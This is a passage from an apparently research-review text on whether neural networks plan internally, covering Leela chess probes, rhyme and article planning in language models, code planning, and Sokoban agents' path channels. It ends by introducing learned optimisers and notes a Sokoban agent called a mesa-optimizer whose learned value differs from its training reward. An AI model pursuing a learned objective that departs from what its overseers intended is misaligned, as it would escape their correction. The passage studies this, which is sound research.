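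To study alternatives, they used graphs with two correct paths and one decoy, with no intermediate nodes in common. For the problems a model solved, they divided the prompt's mutual information with the unused correct path by its mutual information with the decoy. A ratio above 1 means the model kept more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy. They tested models trained to predict one token at a time and models trained to predict several at once.

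| Path length | Training target | Ratio | Problems solved (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nodes | Next token | 7.60 | 92 |
| 4 nodes | Several tokens | 6.29 | 88 |
| 6 nodes | Next token | 1.45 | 60 |
| 6 nodes | Several tokens | 1.82 | 85 |

The models distinguished the unused answer from the decoy clearly on short paths, but much less clearly on long ones. If the three paths are the only ways out of the start, a model that picked one at random and followed it to the end would be right two-thirds of the time, so the 60 per cent in the third row is not evidence of planning.

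Even the high ratios do not show that the model compares the two correct paths. It could keep information about both without comparing them, by recording which nodes connect to the goal, as Saparov and colleagues' graph-searching networks did. Since both answers are correct, the task does not require a comparison. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also did not test whether altering the stored information changes the answer.

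*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) argues that three claims need separate evidence: that a model's activations contain information about an alternative, that the model worked the alternative out, and that it used the result to choose. Sion tried to establish the first claim for paths a language model had not chosen, but did not succeed. A probe identified these paths in 2.0 per cent of 293 pairs of problems, compared with 19.5 per cent for a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice.

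A follow-up also found that when there are few candidates, a probe that can tell which one the model chose can identify the unchosen one by elimination. On problems Sion designed to prevent this, the probe was right 52.1 per cent of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing between two options. Sion does not conclude that the information was absent, because a different probe might have found it.

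### How far this is from a search tree

The search program that Leela learned from can abandon a poor line partway and spend more time on a better one. No experiment has shown that the policy network does this internally. To demonstrate it, researchers would have to show that a bad result on one line, reached in an early layer, causes later layers to begin work on another.

The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied has 15 layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence, whereas the Sokoban agents can revise a plan over several steps of computation. Evaluating lines in parallel takes less time but requires more space. With 30 legal moves at each turn, there are 27,000 possible lines of three moves. The Leela network holds 64 × 768 = 49,152 numbers after each layer, fewer than two for each line. Any search inside it must therefore be limited to a few lines, which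 something like pattern recognition would have to select.

Each node of a search tree is also a complete position, whereas the evidence from Leela concerns the squares where pieces land. Jenner wrote that the team's first idea was to probe for future board positions. They found it hard to decide what to probe for, especially when several futures are plausible.

A search tree also branches at the opponent's turns, and the value of a line depends on its outcome against the opponent's best reply. Cruz's probes decoded the opponent's moves from the activations with high accuracy, but patching the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect when they differed from the squares of the player's moves. Jenner's team noticed a head that seems to attend to the opponent's likely moves but did not investigate it further. Most of the puzzles in these experiments have one obvious reply, so they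 cannot show whether Leela compares several replies.

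## Planning a sentence towards a chosen word

In chess, the opponent's reply can spoil a plan, but a language model writes every word of a sentence itself, so it could choose the last word first and then choose earlier words that lead up to it. This would be planning towards a goal, which requires more than look-ahead. The goal must also persist from one forward pass to the next, since the model runs a new pass for every token.

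### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for latent planning, which is planning in a model's activations rather than its written text. The first, *forward planning*, requires that the model internally represent a later word or concept and that this representation cause the model to write it. Decoding the word from the activations is not enough to meet this condition. The second, *backward planning*, requires that the same representation also cause the model to write earlier words that make the later one fit.

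The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" probably meets only one of these conditions. A model may already represent Austin when it processes "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later, which would be forward planning. Backward planning would also require the representation of Austin to cause the word "is", which is unlikely because a model can predict "is" without representing Austin.

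Forward planning alone can therefore mean just having an answer ready early, which is close to what Wu and colleagues call pre-caching. Backward planning involves look-ahead, because a word planned for later influences an earlier one.

### A rhyming couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Hanna and Ameisen based their conditions on an experiment that Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The experiment studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The team trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward layers using 30 million sparse features, similar to those Lin and colleagues used for BT4. They could then trace which features had activated which others for a given output. Because the second network only approximates the original model, they tested their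 findings by suppressing or boosting features in the original.

Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line and choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

Tracing back from "rabbit" showed that features at the word "it" activate features for rhymes with that sound, which in turn activate features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". Both sets of features are active at the line break, before the model has written any of the second line. When the model reaches the end of that line, the "rabbit" features from the line break help to activate other features that make it write "rabbit".

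To find out where this information matters, the team intervened at one token at a time, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding a "green" feature from another poem. The ending changed only when they intervened at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" elsewhere should do little, because those features are active only at the line break, but adding "green" could in principle have worked at any token.

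The team then looked for backward planning by tracing the word "like" in the middle of the line. The same "rabbit" features at the line break had activated features that usually come before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", with no comparison. The planned ending had therefore influenced the sentence's structure as well as its last word.

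In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues injected features for "rabbit" and "green". The model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. After a first line about moonlight, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", where the earlier words lead up to the colour. In a poem about a bot named Claude, it produced "who tried to be helpful and green", where they do not. The 70 per cent figure therefore measures how often the model reached the chosen word (forward planning), and the evidence that it chose earlier words to lead up to that word (backward planning) comes from individual examples.

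The model had two candidate words at the line break, and suppressing "rabbit" led it to write a different line ending in "habit". This resembles search, but the experiment does not show that the model worked out a line for each word and compared the lines. It may have chosen between the words and composed a line only for the stronger one.

Like the chess experiments, the study shows that the mechanism exists but not how common it is. The team found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the transcoder may have missed them in the other half, or that the model does not always plan. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes.

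### Choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming

Hanna and Ameisen looked for much shorter plans in five open models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. In one task, the models completed sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to write "a" or "an" before it writes the noun that determines which is correct. Of the 458 nouns in the test, 105 require "an".

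A model that does not use the coming noun should write "a", which is much more common in English than "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a". The models with 4 and 8 billion weights sometimes wrote "an" where it was required, and only the largest model did so in more than 80 per cent of those cases.

The small models failed despite having the knowledge they needed. In a similar task, they tended to continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "are" and then, correctly, "1". They could work out the number, but it did not affect their choice of verb.

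In the model with 14 billion weights, features for "accountant" are active before the article and activate other features that promote "an". Setting these planning features to zero made the correct article less likely. When a model had failed, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Both changes mattered mainly for nouns that require "an", presumably because "a" is the default and needs no plan. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not improve the results.

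The "accountant" features raise the probability of "an" mostly through other features, such as those that promote the article. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the "accountant" features while holding all the others fixed, the effect was much weaker. The model might instead treat "an accountant" as a single unit. They consider this kind of explanation implausible in the example about dogs, where the larger models also plan, because "is 1 dog" is hardly a fixed expression.

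Results in other languages were mixed. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, even the largest model used the feminine "la" correctly less than 60 per cent of the time, and it had few planning features. Chinese requires a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". On ten Chinese sentences, replacing the features for one noun with those for another changed the measure word as expected in up to 52 per cent of cases. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models learn to plan one task at a time and do not have a general mechanism for planning.

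### Couplets in Qwen-3

Writing a rhyming couplet requires planning further ahead than choosing between "a" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen gave the same models the first lines of 985 couplets, and the largest model wrote a second line with a proper rhyme for about 60 per cent of them.

The model seems to rhyme mostly without choosing the last word in advance. The larger models write most of the second line with little sign of a planned word. Near the end of that line, features detect the approaching line break and direct attention back to the end of the first line. The model then retrieves the sound of the first line's last word and picks a word that rhymes with it.

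To test for forward planning, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The largest model then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, a substantial effect given that it normally rhymes only 60 per cent of the time.

The test for backward planning asked whether the rest of the line had prepared for the new rhyme. It had three steps:

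- The model wrote one second line normally and another while the researchers steered it towards a new rhyme.
- The researchers removed the last word of both lines.
- The model read each line again and supplied a last word, with steering towards the new rhyme in both cases.

Steering changed the middle of the line, and in the larger models the change was greater than random variation would explain, but it did not make the new rhyme more likely. The line written under steering led to that rhyme about as often as the line written without steering. If steering had made the model prepare for the new rhyme, the steered line should have led to it more often.

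The test could miss weak preparation, because the steering stayed on during the second reading and may have influenced the last word more than the rest of the line did. The results for the two largest models also leaned slightly towards backward planning.

There were signs of planning a few words ahead. In some couplets, features for "night" were already active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features in the middle of simple children's stories. A successful output had to contain the word, make sense, and include a phrase that led up to the word, such as "had a recurring dream". Even in the largest model, only about 10 per cent of outputs met all three requirements.

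### The line break in larger open models

Ma and Rui tested whether open models store a rhyme at the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. They studied fourteen models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest of which has 70 billion weights.

They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word the model would write. In the larger models, a probe at the line break did clearly better than one at the first word of the second line. The gap grew with model size, from 11 percentage points in the smallest Gemma-3 model to 38 in the largest. But the line break might simply hold information about the word before it.

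To test whether the model uses this information, Ma and Rui paired first lines that differ in their last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied activations from the "fear" version into the "fright" version at a single token and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". In one patched run, the second line ended with "someone would appear".

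In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break at layer 33 redirected the rhyme in 63 per cent of cases. Patching the last word of the first line worked well in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, where patching the line break began to work. The information that controls the rhyme therefore seems to move from the word to the line break. No other model showed a clear effect at the line break. The table gives the percentage of rhymes redirected when Ma and Rui patched every layer at once.

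| Model | Patch at last word of first line | Patch at line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. They ran the "fright" line with only its last word patched and recorded what these heads sent to the line break. They then inserted only those outputs into an unpatched run. This redirected 57 per cent of rhymes, about 90 per cent of the effect of replacing everything at the line break in the best layer. Random sets of heads had no effect. The exact figures are uncertain because the experiment used only five pairs of lines, and the success rate at layer 33 ranged from 40 to 90 per cent across the pairs.

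In the table, an effect at the line break is better evidence of planning than an effect at the last word. Patching the last word makes the model behave as if it had read "fear" instead of "fright", which would change the rhyme even if the model looked back for it only at the end of the second line, as Qwen-3 seems to do. An effect at the line break means that the model has stored the rhyme somewhere other than the word itself. This is still evidence only of forward planning, because Ma and Rui did not measure whether the words before the rhyme had changed to suit it, and their prompts already contained the opening words of the second line, such as "and hoped that".

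### Steering 23 open models

A wider survey comes from Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, who tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Their method needs no transcoder. To steer a model from rhymes with "-ing" to rhymes with "-ight", they recorded its activations at the end of 85 first lines of each kind and calculated

$$s = 1.5\,\left(\bar{x}_{\text{-ight}} - \bar{x}_{\text{-ing}}\right)$$

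Each x̄ is the average activation for one kind of line. Subtracting one average from the other removes what the two kinds have in common, which should leave mainly the difference in rhyme. The researchers added this difference at a single token of a new first line and let the model write the second.

One first line described a house of "sturdy, reddish brick". Without steering, Gemma2 9B favoured a second line about standing for years and "enduring every trick". Steering towards the rhyme "-ain" changed the ending to "enduring sun and rain". The words before the rhyme changed too, and "sun and" leads naturally to "rain" but not to "trick". In four such examples, two attention heads carried between 59 and 93 per cent of the steering's effect on the first word that differed between the lines.

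To measure backward planning on a larger scale, Maar and colleagues took the second lines of couplets that a model had written and deleted the last word. The model then had to complete each line without the first line or any other sign that it belonged to a couplet. Every model supplied a word with the right sound more often than chance, as expected if the lines had been leading up to a rhyme. For lines written under steering, the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the original rhyme for ordinary lines.

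Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal, even in models with a billion weights. However, a model might pass their test without planning the rhyme. Many first lines that end in "-ight" are about night or light, and a second line on the same subject could lead to one of those words anyway. Steering reduces this problem but may not remove it, because the average of 85 such lines could also reflect some of their shared subject matter. The test also cannot show how early the preparation began, since a change to only the one or two words before the rhyme could be enough to pass it.

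The survey also found that most models plan for a sound more readily than for a particular word. When the researchers steered towards either "night" or "light", which rhyme, the probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, had separate features for "rabbit" and "habit".

Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In the other models, steering worked at the last word of the first line. This agrees with Ma and Rui's result for Gemma3 27B and adds Gemma2 9B, which they did not test. But even Gemma3 27B does not depend on the line break alone for the rhyme. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to either the line break or the last word, the model could still rhyme and plan well, and it failed only when they blocked both.

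They tried the same method on short questions. For example, steering a model from the answer "an eye" towards "a heart" also shifted the article it wrote first from "an" towards "a". The article shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models, although steering often failed to change the answer itself.

Another test separates planning from improvisation. Gemma3 27B had to say how many keys remain after four of seven are lost. Steering it towards the answer 1 made it write "is" instead of "are" in 93 per cent of runs and then "1" in 58 per cent. To check whether the verb alone had led to the wrong number, the researchers wrote "is" into the prompt without steering. The model never answered "1", so the steering must have changed the number as well as the verb. This case was unusually clear, however, and across all the prompts steering changed the number less than 10 per cent of the time.

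### Planning in code

Poems and articles are convenient test cases because researchers know roughly where the planned word will appear. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) use a definition meant to work for any text. They count a feature as planning for a later token if that token is among those the feature most strongly promotes. Suppressing the feature must also change the next token and at least one token after that, and prevent the later token from appearing.

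They applied this to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. Given the line about the carrot, it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met both requirements, and the features for "habit" affected the output only just before that word. This suggests that the small model improvised the rhyme, although Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned one for the same line.

The team also examined 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve. They found planning in 13 and only improvisation in 11, and could not classify the other 36. In one planning case, the model had to write code to sort a list of school marks by the second item in each entry, which has index 1 in Python. After naming the list, it had to write a comma and then a sorting rule containing that number. Features that promote "1" were already active before the comma. When the researchers suppressed them, the model closed the bracket without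 writing the rule.

The comma makes sense only if something follows it, so planning is a reasonable explanation here. In general, though, the definition may be too easy to satisfy. A feature might affect the next token for reasons unrelated to the later one, and suppressing it could still change the rest of the program so that the later token is never needed. Nainani and colleagues exclude cases where the output becomes nonsense or the later token already appears in the prompt, but this problem remains.

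### Why the findings differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the models. Larger ones generally plan more reliably, but size does not explain where they store a rhyme. Gemma2 9B stores it at the line break, while Llama-3.1-70B, with almost eight times as many weights, does not. No one has yet identified which difference in design or training is responsible.

Other differences depend on how researchers look for a plan. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, used four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights to repeat the test of injecting a word at different positions. Lindsey and colleagues had found their features by tracing back from a completed rhyme, but Jacopin had no such tracing tool for these models and selected features by the words they promote. Injecting these features at the line break made the chosen word the first word of the new line in 703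 of 720 samples and did not change the rhyme. Because the features make a model write a word immediately, they are poorly suited to finding a plan to write it later.

To avoid relying on features, Jacopin also replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. These small models therefore seem to store little or no usable information about the rhyme at the line break, which agrees with Ma and Rui's results for models of similar size.

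Definitions matter most for Qwen-3, on which three of the groups seem to disagree. Hanna and Ameisen report little backward planning, Maar and colleagues find it in every model, and Ma and Rui find that the line break has almost no influence. All three results could be correct if Qwen-3 retrieves the rhyme from the first line late in the second and then adjusts only the last few words. It would then pass the test of completing the line on its own, without storing the rhyme at the line break or preparing for it across the whole line.

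The task also affects how much a model gains from planning. Articles are very common in ordinary text, so choosing them correctly lowers the training loss far more often than composing a good couplet does. Hanna and Ameisen add that backward planning is hard to learn, because preparing for a noun and preparing for a rhyme require different mechanisms. They suggest that a model learns to plan backward only after it has exhausted simpler ways to reduce the loss.

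### Models before further training

Most of these models had further training after text prediction, so several of the groups also tested base models, which are trained only to predict text.

The base models in Maar and colleagues' survey passed the test of completing a line without its couplet, though they generally scored lower than the further-trained versions. Steering at the line break also worked in the base versions of Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, so these models must have learned to store a rhyme there before the further training. Jacopin's models showed no plan at the line break and were also all base models, but their small size could explain the result.

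Hanna and Ameisen found no consistent advantage for either the base versions of Qwen-3 or the versions with further training. The base versions were slightly better at choosing "an". The further-trained versions were much better at choosing "is" in the counting task, perhaps because their training included more mathematics.

In the programming experiment, the base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 tasks in which the version with further training improvised, but only 7 of the 13 in which that version planned. This comparison favours the version with further training, because the researchers had selected tasks that it could solve. They still found planning features in the base model. In a task about a numerical sequence, some of these features pointed to a token in the correct formula and others to a token in a wrong one. The base model wrote the wrong formula, but it wrote the correct one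 when the researchers suppressed the features for the wrong token. Nainani and colleagues conclude that further training improves the choice between plans and does not create the ability to plan.

Further training may have a larger effect on how early a model settles on the topic of a whole response. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) gave models open-ended prompts and measured how widely the possible topics of their answers varied. Models with further training had largely narrowed down the topic before writing the first token, while base models had not. When the researchers supplied an opening on a different topic, the models with further training became less certain about what to write next. This is consistent with the opening disrupting a plan, but it could also reflect a strong habit of answering such prompts in the same way. A topic is also much less specific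 than a word, and the experiment does not test whether the models shape their sentences to reach a chosen word.

Training on text prediction alone can therefore teach a model to plan over short distances, and some models trained this way also store a rhyme. How Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to make its longer plans is still unknown, because Lindsey and colleagues studied only the finished model.

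## Plans that form and change inside Sokoban agents

Researchers have observed agents that play Sokoban dropping one plan and forming another, which none of the experiments on chess or text showed. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares on a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. These agents learned from reward, without demonstrations.

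The network comes from *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019). Each Sokoban level has four boxes and four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The agent gains 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing a box off a target, and gains 10 for completing the level. It also receives a small penalty for each step, which favours quick solutions.

The network has no built-in search procedure or model of the game's rules. Its memory is laid out like the board, with a list of numbers for each square in each of three layers. The layers run one after another, and the network repeats this cycle, called a tick, three times before every move, for a total of nine layers of computation. The memory carries over between moves, so the network can continue a calculation from one move to the next.

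After a billion steps of training, the agent solved 99 per cent of new levels. Guez and colleagues then made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of harder levels, which gave the network more time to compute. The success rate rose by about 5 per cent, but a recurrent network without the board-shaped memory did not improve. The researchers treated the benefit from extra time as a sign of planning, along with good performance on new levels and learning from little data. All three describe behaviour, however, and a network that used complicated learned heuristics instead of planning might show them too.

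### Reading a plan from the squares

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan inside a network of this kind. They trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each prediction is one of the four directions or "never".

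Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square. For comparison, Bush and colleagues trained probes on what the board shows at that square, such as a wall or a box, and on the surrounding 3 × 3 squares. They scored each answer with F1, which combines the share of the probe's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The table gives the average F1 over the five answers, so that "never", which is correct for most squares, does not dominate.

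| Input to the probe | Agent's approach | Box push |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Contents of 3 × 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Second layer's activations for the square | 0.86 | 0.93 |

This comparison is less strict than the one Jenner and colleagues made with a randomly weighted copy of their network, because even a random network would mix in some information from more distant squares. But a linear probe that receives only the numbers for one square cannot trace a route across the board, so the network must have computed most of the route itself.

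The network's plan seems to be more like a map with arrows than a list of moves. The arrows show the route for each box but not the order in which the agent will move the boxes. Probes trained to predict the agent's action a given number of steps ahead did only slightly better than their baseline, although they had 64 times as many weights.

### How the plan grows and changes

Because the probes work at every tick, Bush and colleagues could follow a plan as it developed. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until the two ends met, and often several routes grew at once.

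Some early plans could not have solved the level. In one level, the first decoded plan was to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target. This would have blocked the agent's way to another box and target, making the level unsolvable. A few ticks later, the plan had changed to a longer route that left the corridor free. In other levels, two boxes initially had routes to the same target, and one was then redirected to another.

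The researchers also changed the board during play. When they added a wall across a planned route, the arrows shifted to a route around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in three of their five published examples. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop updating them.

These are individual examples from levels that the researchers designed, so they do not show how often plans change in this way, but two broader measurements support them. Over 1,000 levels, the decoded plans became steadily more accurate while the agent stood still for five steps. The second measurement used levels with one box and target at the far end of a corridor and another box next to a target at the entrance. Pushing the entrance box straight onto the target beside it blocks the corridor. The agent solved at least half of these levels without extra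 steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed two extra steps to do so when it was 10 squares long and three when it was 14. This is what one would expect if the plan has to extend backward from the far end before it can affect the first push.

### Making the agent follow another plan

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. A linear probe has a list of weights for each answer, which is also a direction in the network's activations. They added that direction to the numbers stored for a square:

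$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

Here g is the list of 32 numbers for the square at (x, y), and w_k is the probe's direction for answer k, such as "left" or "never".

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers added "never" to the squares of the short route and the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

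| Edited layer | Agent's path | Agent's path, random direction | Box's route | Box's route, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The figures are percentages. The random directions sometimes worked, and their results varied widely, but the probes' directions did much better in every layer.

Similar edits could also improve the agent's play. Bush and colleagues made 200 levels with a corridor that a box could block, and the agent could not solve any of them without extra time. Adding an arrow that led into the corridor, or one that pushed the box out of the way, let it solve some of them immediately. Jenner's team had no comparable result for Leela.

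This ability appeared early in training. Bush and colleagues examined a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million of 250 million training steps. Most of the improvement in the decoded plans occurred in that period, and the copies with better plans also benefited more from extra time.

### Pacing to gain time

The agent sometimes gives itself extra time by walking in a small loop. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that their version often returned to the square where it started without touching a box, despite a 0.1-point penalty for each step. They recorded 13,702 of these loops in medium-difficulty levels, most of them starting within the first five steps.

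Training on reward could favour these loops. A two-step loop loses the agent 0.2 points, and completing a level earns 10. By a rough calculation, the loop makes up for that loss if the extra computation raises the chance of completing the level by at least 2 percentage points.

Several results suggest that most of the loops serve this purpose. Plans decoded at the start of a loop had an F1 score of 51 per cent, compared with 68 per cent at the same point in other levels. The plans then improved by 0.96 points per step during loops and by 0.60 points outside them. Forcing the agent to stand still for the first six steps of a level removed about 75 per cent of the early loops. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the length of a loop instead of moving through it, the agent then made the same moves as it had after the loop for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of the levels.

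They also trained new agents that could choose to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more often the agents stood still, while the total number of steps spent standing still or looping stayed about the same. Some loops are probably accidental, since they remained when the penalty for standing still was small, and the plan did not always improve faster during them.

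The extra time mainly prevented early mistakes. When the agent needed six extra steps to solve a level but didn't get them, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too soon, before the rest of its plan was ready.

### How the network stores and extends a path

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. The network keeps 96 numbers for each square, 32 in each of its three layers, and they examined every one. They call the map of one such number across the whole board a channel. In many channels, a high value at a square means that a box there will later be pushed in a particular direction. Other channels represent the agent's own future movements in the same way. Researchers can therefore read the plan directly from these *path channels*, without a probe.

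To check this, the researchers erased what channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute it from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the difference is not just due to there being more path channels.

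The network extends a path with *kernels*, small sets of weights that compute a square's new value from the values of its neighbours. In a simplified example with nine squares, B is the box, T is the target and # is a wall. The box has to stay within these squares, but the player can walk around the outside. An arrow shows which way the player would push a box on that square.

```
Start        Extended     Settled

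B  ·  ·      B  →  ↓      B  ·  ·
·  #  ↓      ↓  #  ↓      ↓  #  ·
·  →  T      →  →  T      →  →  T
```

At the start, the box's square has high values for both "right" and "down", which the diagram cannot show. Arrows in the squares next to the target point into it. One kernel then copies "right" from the box's square to the square to its right, and another copies "down" to the square below. Other kernels work backward from the target, copying "down" to the top right corner and "right" to the bottom left corner, which completes both routes. In this example the forward and backward paths happen to meet at the corners, but the network also has weaker kernels that turn a path in a new direction.

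The network then has to choose between the two values on the box's square. Channels for different directions suppress one another, so a small advantage grows. Suppose "down" starts at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5, and each update adds half of a channel's own value and subtracts half of its rival's. The values become 0.65 and 0.45, then 0.75 and 0.35, then 0.95 and 0.15. The route that starts with "down" wins, and the other disappears from the plan. (These numbers are invented, and the real network also limits how large the values can become.)

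If there is also a wall in the top right corner, the path to the right runs into it, and the network gives the "right" channel a negative value there. The same kernel that extends paths backward from the target also carries this negative value backward, first to the middle of the top row and then to the box. This weakens "right" at the box, so the network drops the blocked path and chooses "down", even if "down" was slightly weaker at first.

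Taufeeque and colleagues tested both parts of this account. When they cut the connections through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, both routes stayed active. In a larger level with a dead end, they made the negative values at the wall positive, and the network planned a route through the wall. They repeated this change in 512 levels where part of a plan had faded next to a negative value. It prevented the fading in 85.1 per cent of cases in the channels for distant moves, and in 48.9 per cent in the channels for the next ten steps or so. The second figure may be lower because negative values also have other functions in those channels, such as suppressing rival directions.

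The researchers also used their knowledge of the mechanism to improve the network without retraining it. The original network could solve zigzag levels only up to 15 × 15 squares, because values faded along long paths. Multiplying the relevant kernels by 1.2 raised the limit to 25 × 25.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, also had path channels, extension kernels and rivalry between directions, although the rivalry was clearer in some than in others. In the main network, this rivalry appeared after about 19 million of 2 billion training steps. The account does not yet explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving an obstacle slightly can change the plan.

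### Whether the agent compares plans

These agents can replace a failed plan with another. In the two-route example, alternative plans also coexist until one suppresses the other.

Whether this counts as search depends on how the network chooses between plans. Taufeeque and colleagues held that search requires choosing the plan with the best predicted outcome, and in 2024 they concluded with low confidence that the agent does not search. They had not found several plans represented at once, and a probe for the value of each plan had failed. The 2025 work found the rival plans but no separate estimate of how good each one is. The network weakens a route when it meets a wall and chooses the route with higher values at the box.

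The network seems to favour whichever route connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with a 7-square route and a 13-square route, and placed both in the network's memory with two squares missing from each. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short one. Since paths normally grow at similar speeds, favouring the first to connect usually selects the shorter route without measuring length.

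Sokoban also makes this kind of planning unusually easy. There is no opponent, and the walls don't move. The boxes and targets are obvious places to start, whereas chess has no fixed end point to work back from. A path can spread across the network's memory in the same way as a box moves across the board.

### Where the goal is

None of these papers locates the agent's goal separately from its plan. Bush and colleagues infer a goal of connecting boxes to targets from the plans themselves. As evidence, they removed the player from the board and found that the network still planned routes from boxes to targets, although it sometimes lost them later. This shows that the planning does not depend on the player's presence, but it does not show that the network represents a goal. The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues leaves finding the goal to future work.

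The 2025 study comes closest to finding a separate representation of the agent's goal. It identifies eight channels that mainly mark where the targets are and help to stop paths at the right squares. But the preference for putting boxes on those targets may exist only in the kernels that grow paths from them. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path channels also work as a learned value function, because positive values spread from targets and negative values from obstacles. On this view, the same activations hold both the plan and its value, so there is no separate goal that researchers could edit to retarget the agent.

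They go further and call the agent a mesa-optimizer, meaning a network that pursues a learned objective through internal reasoning. They note that its learned value differs from the training reward, since the reward penalizes every step and the path channels do not record a route's length. The two-route experiment supports this, but it does not show that the agent has a goal other than solving the level, because a fast but imperfect method of finding short routes would make the same mistake.

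### What may not carry over to imitation

When a Sokoban agent is trained with a reward for solving levels, any behavior that helps it solve them is reinforced, including pacing in a loop at the start. Under imitation training, if the demonstrator walked straight to the first box, pacing would raise the imitator's loss, even if it helped the imitator solve more levels. If the demonstrator paced, the imitator would learn to pace whether or not it used the time to plan.

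The Sokoban network also has more steps to revise a plan. If it stands still for five steps, it gets 45 more layers of computation, three times the depth of Leela's policy network, and its memory keeps the unfinished plan. In a language model, the last layer can feed back into the first only through the token the model writes.

However, recurrence may not be essential for forming a plan. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a ResNet, an image-processing network without recurrence. Guez and colleagues point out that such a network cannot store a partial plan between moves and must plan from scratch at each move.

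The most direct test would be to train the recurrent network by imitation and look for path channels. Guez and colleagues trained their networks to copy an expert's moves, and the three-layer version again did better on new levels than a smaller one. But they measured only how accurately the networks predicted the expert's moves, so the result does not show whether a network trained by imitation forms plans of this kind.

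## What it would mean for a planning network to have an aim

A network that plans needs some way to tell good outcomes from bad ones. If a chess network selects the line that ends in mate, some mechanism inside it must favour mate. That mechanism could take several forms, not all of which amount to an aim.

### Optimisers and learned objectives

The usual definitions come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which calls a system an *optimiser* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function that it represents explicitly. An objective function is a rule that gives every option a score. A chess program that works through lines of play and scores the final positions is an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimiser,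 because its designer did all the searching.

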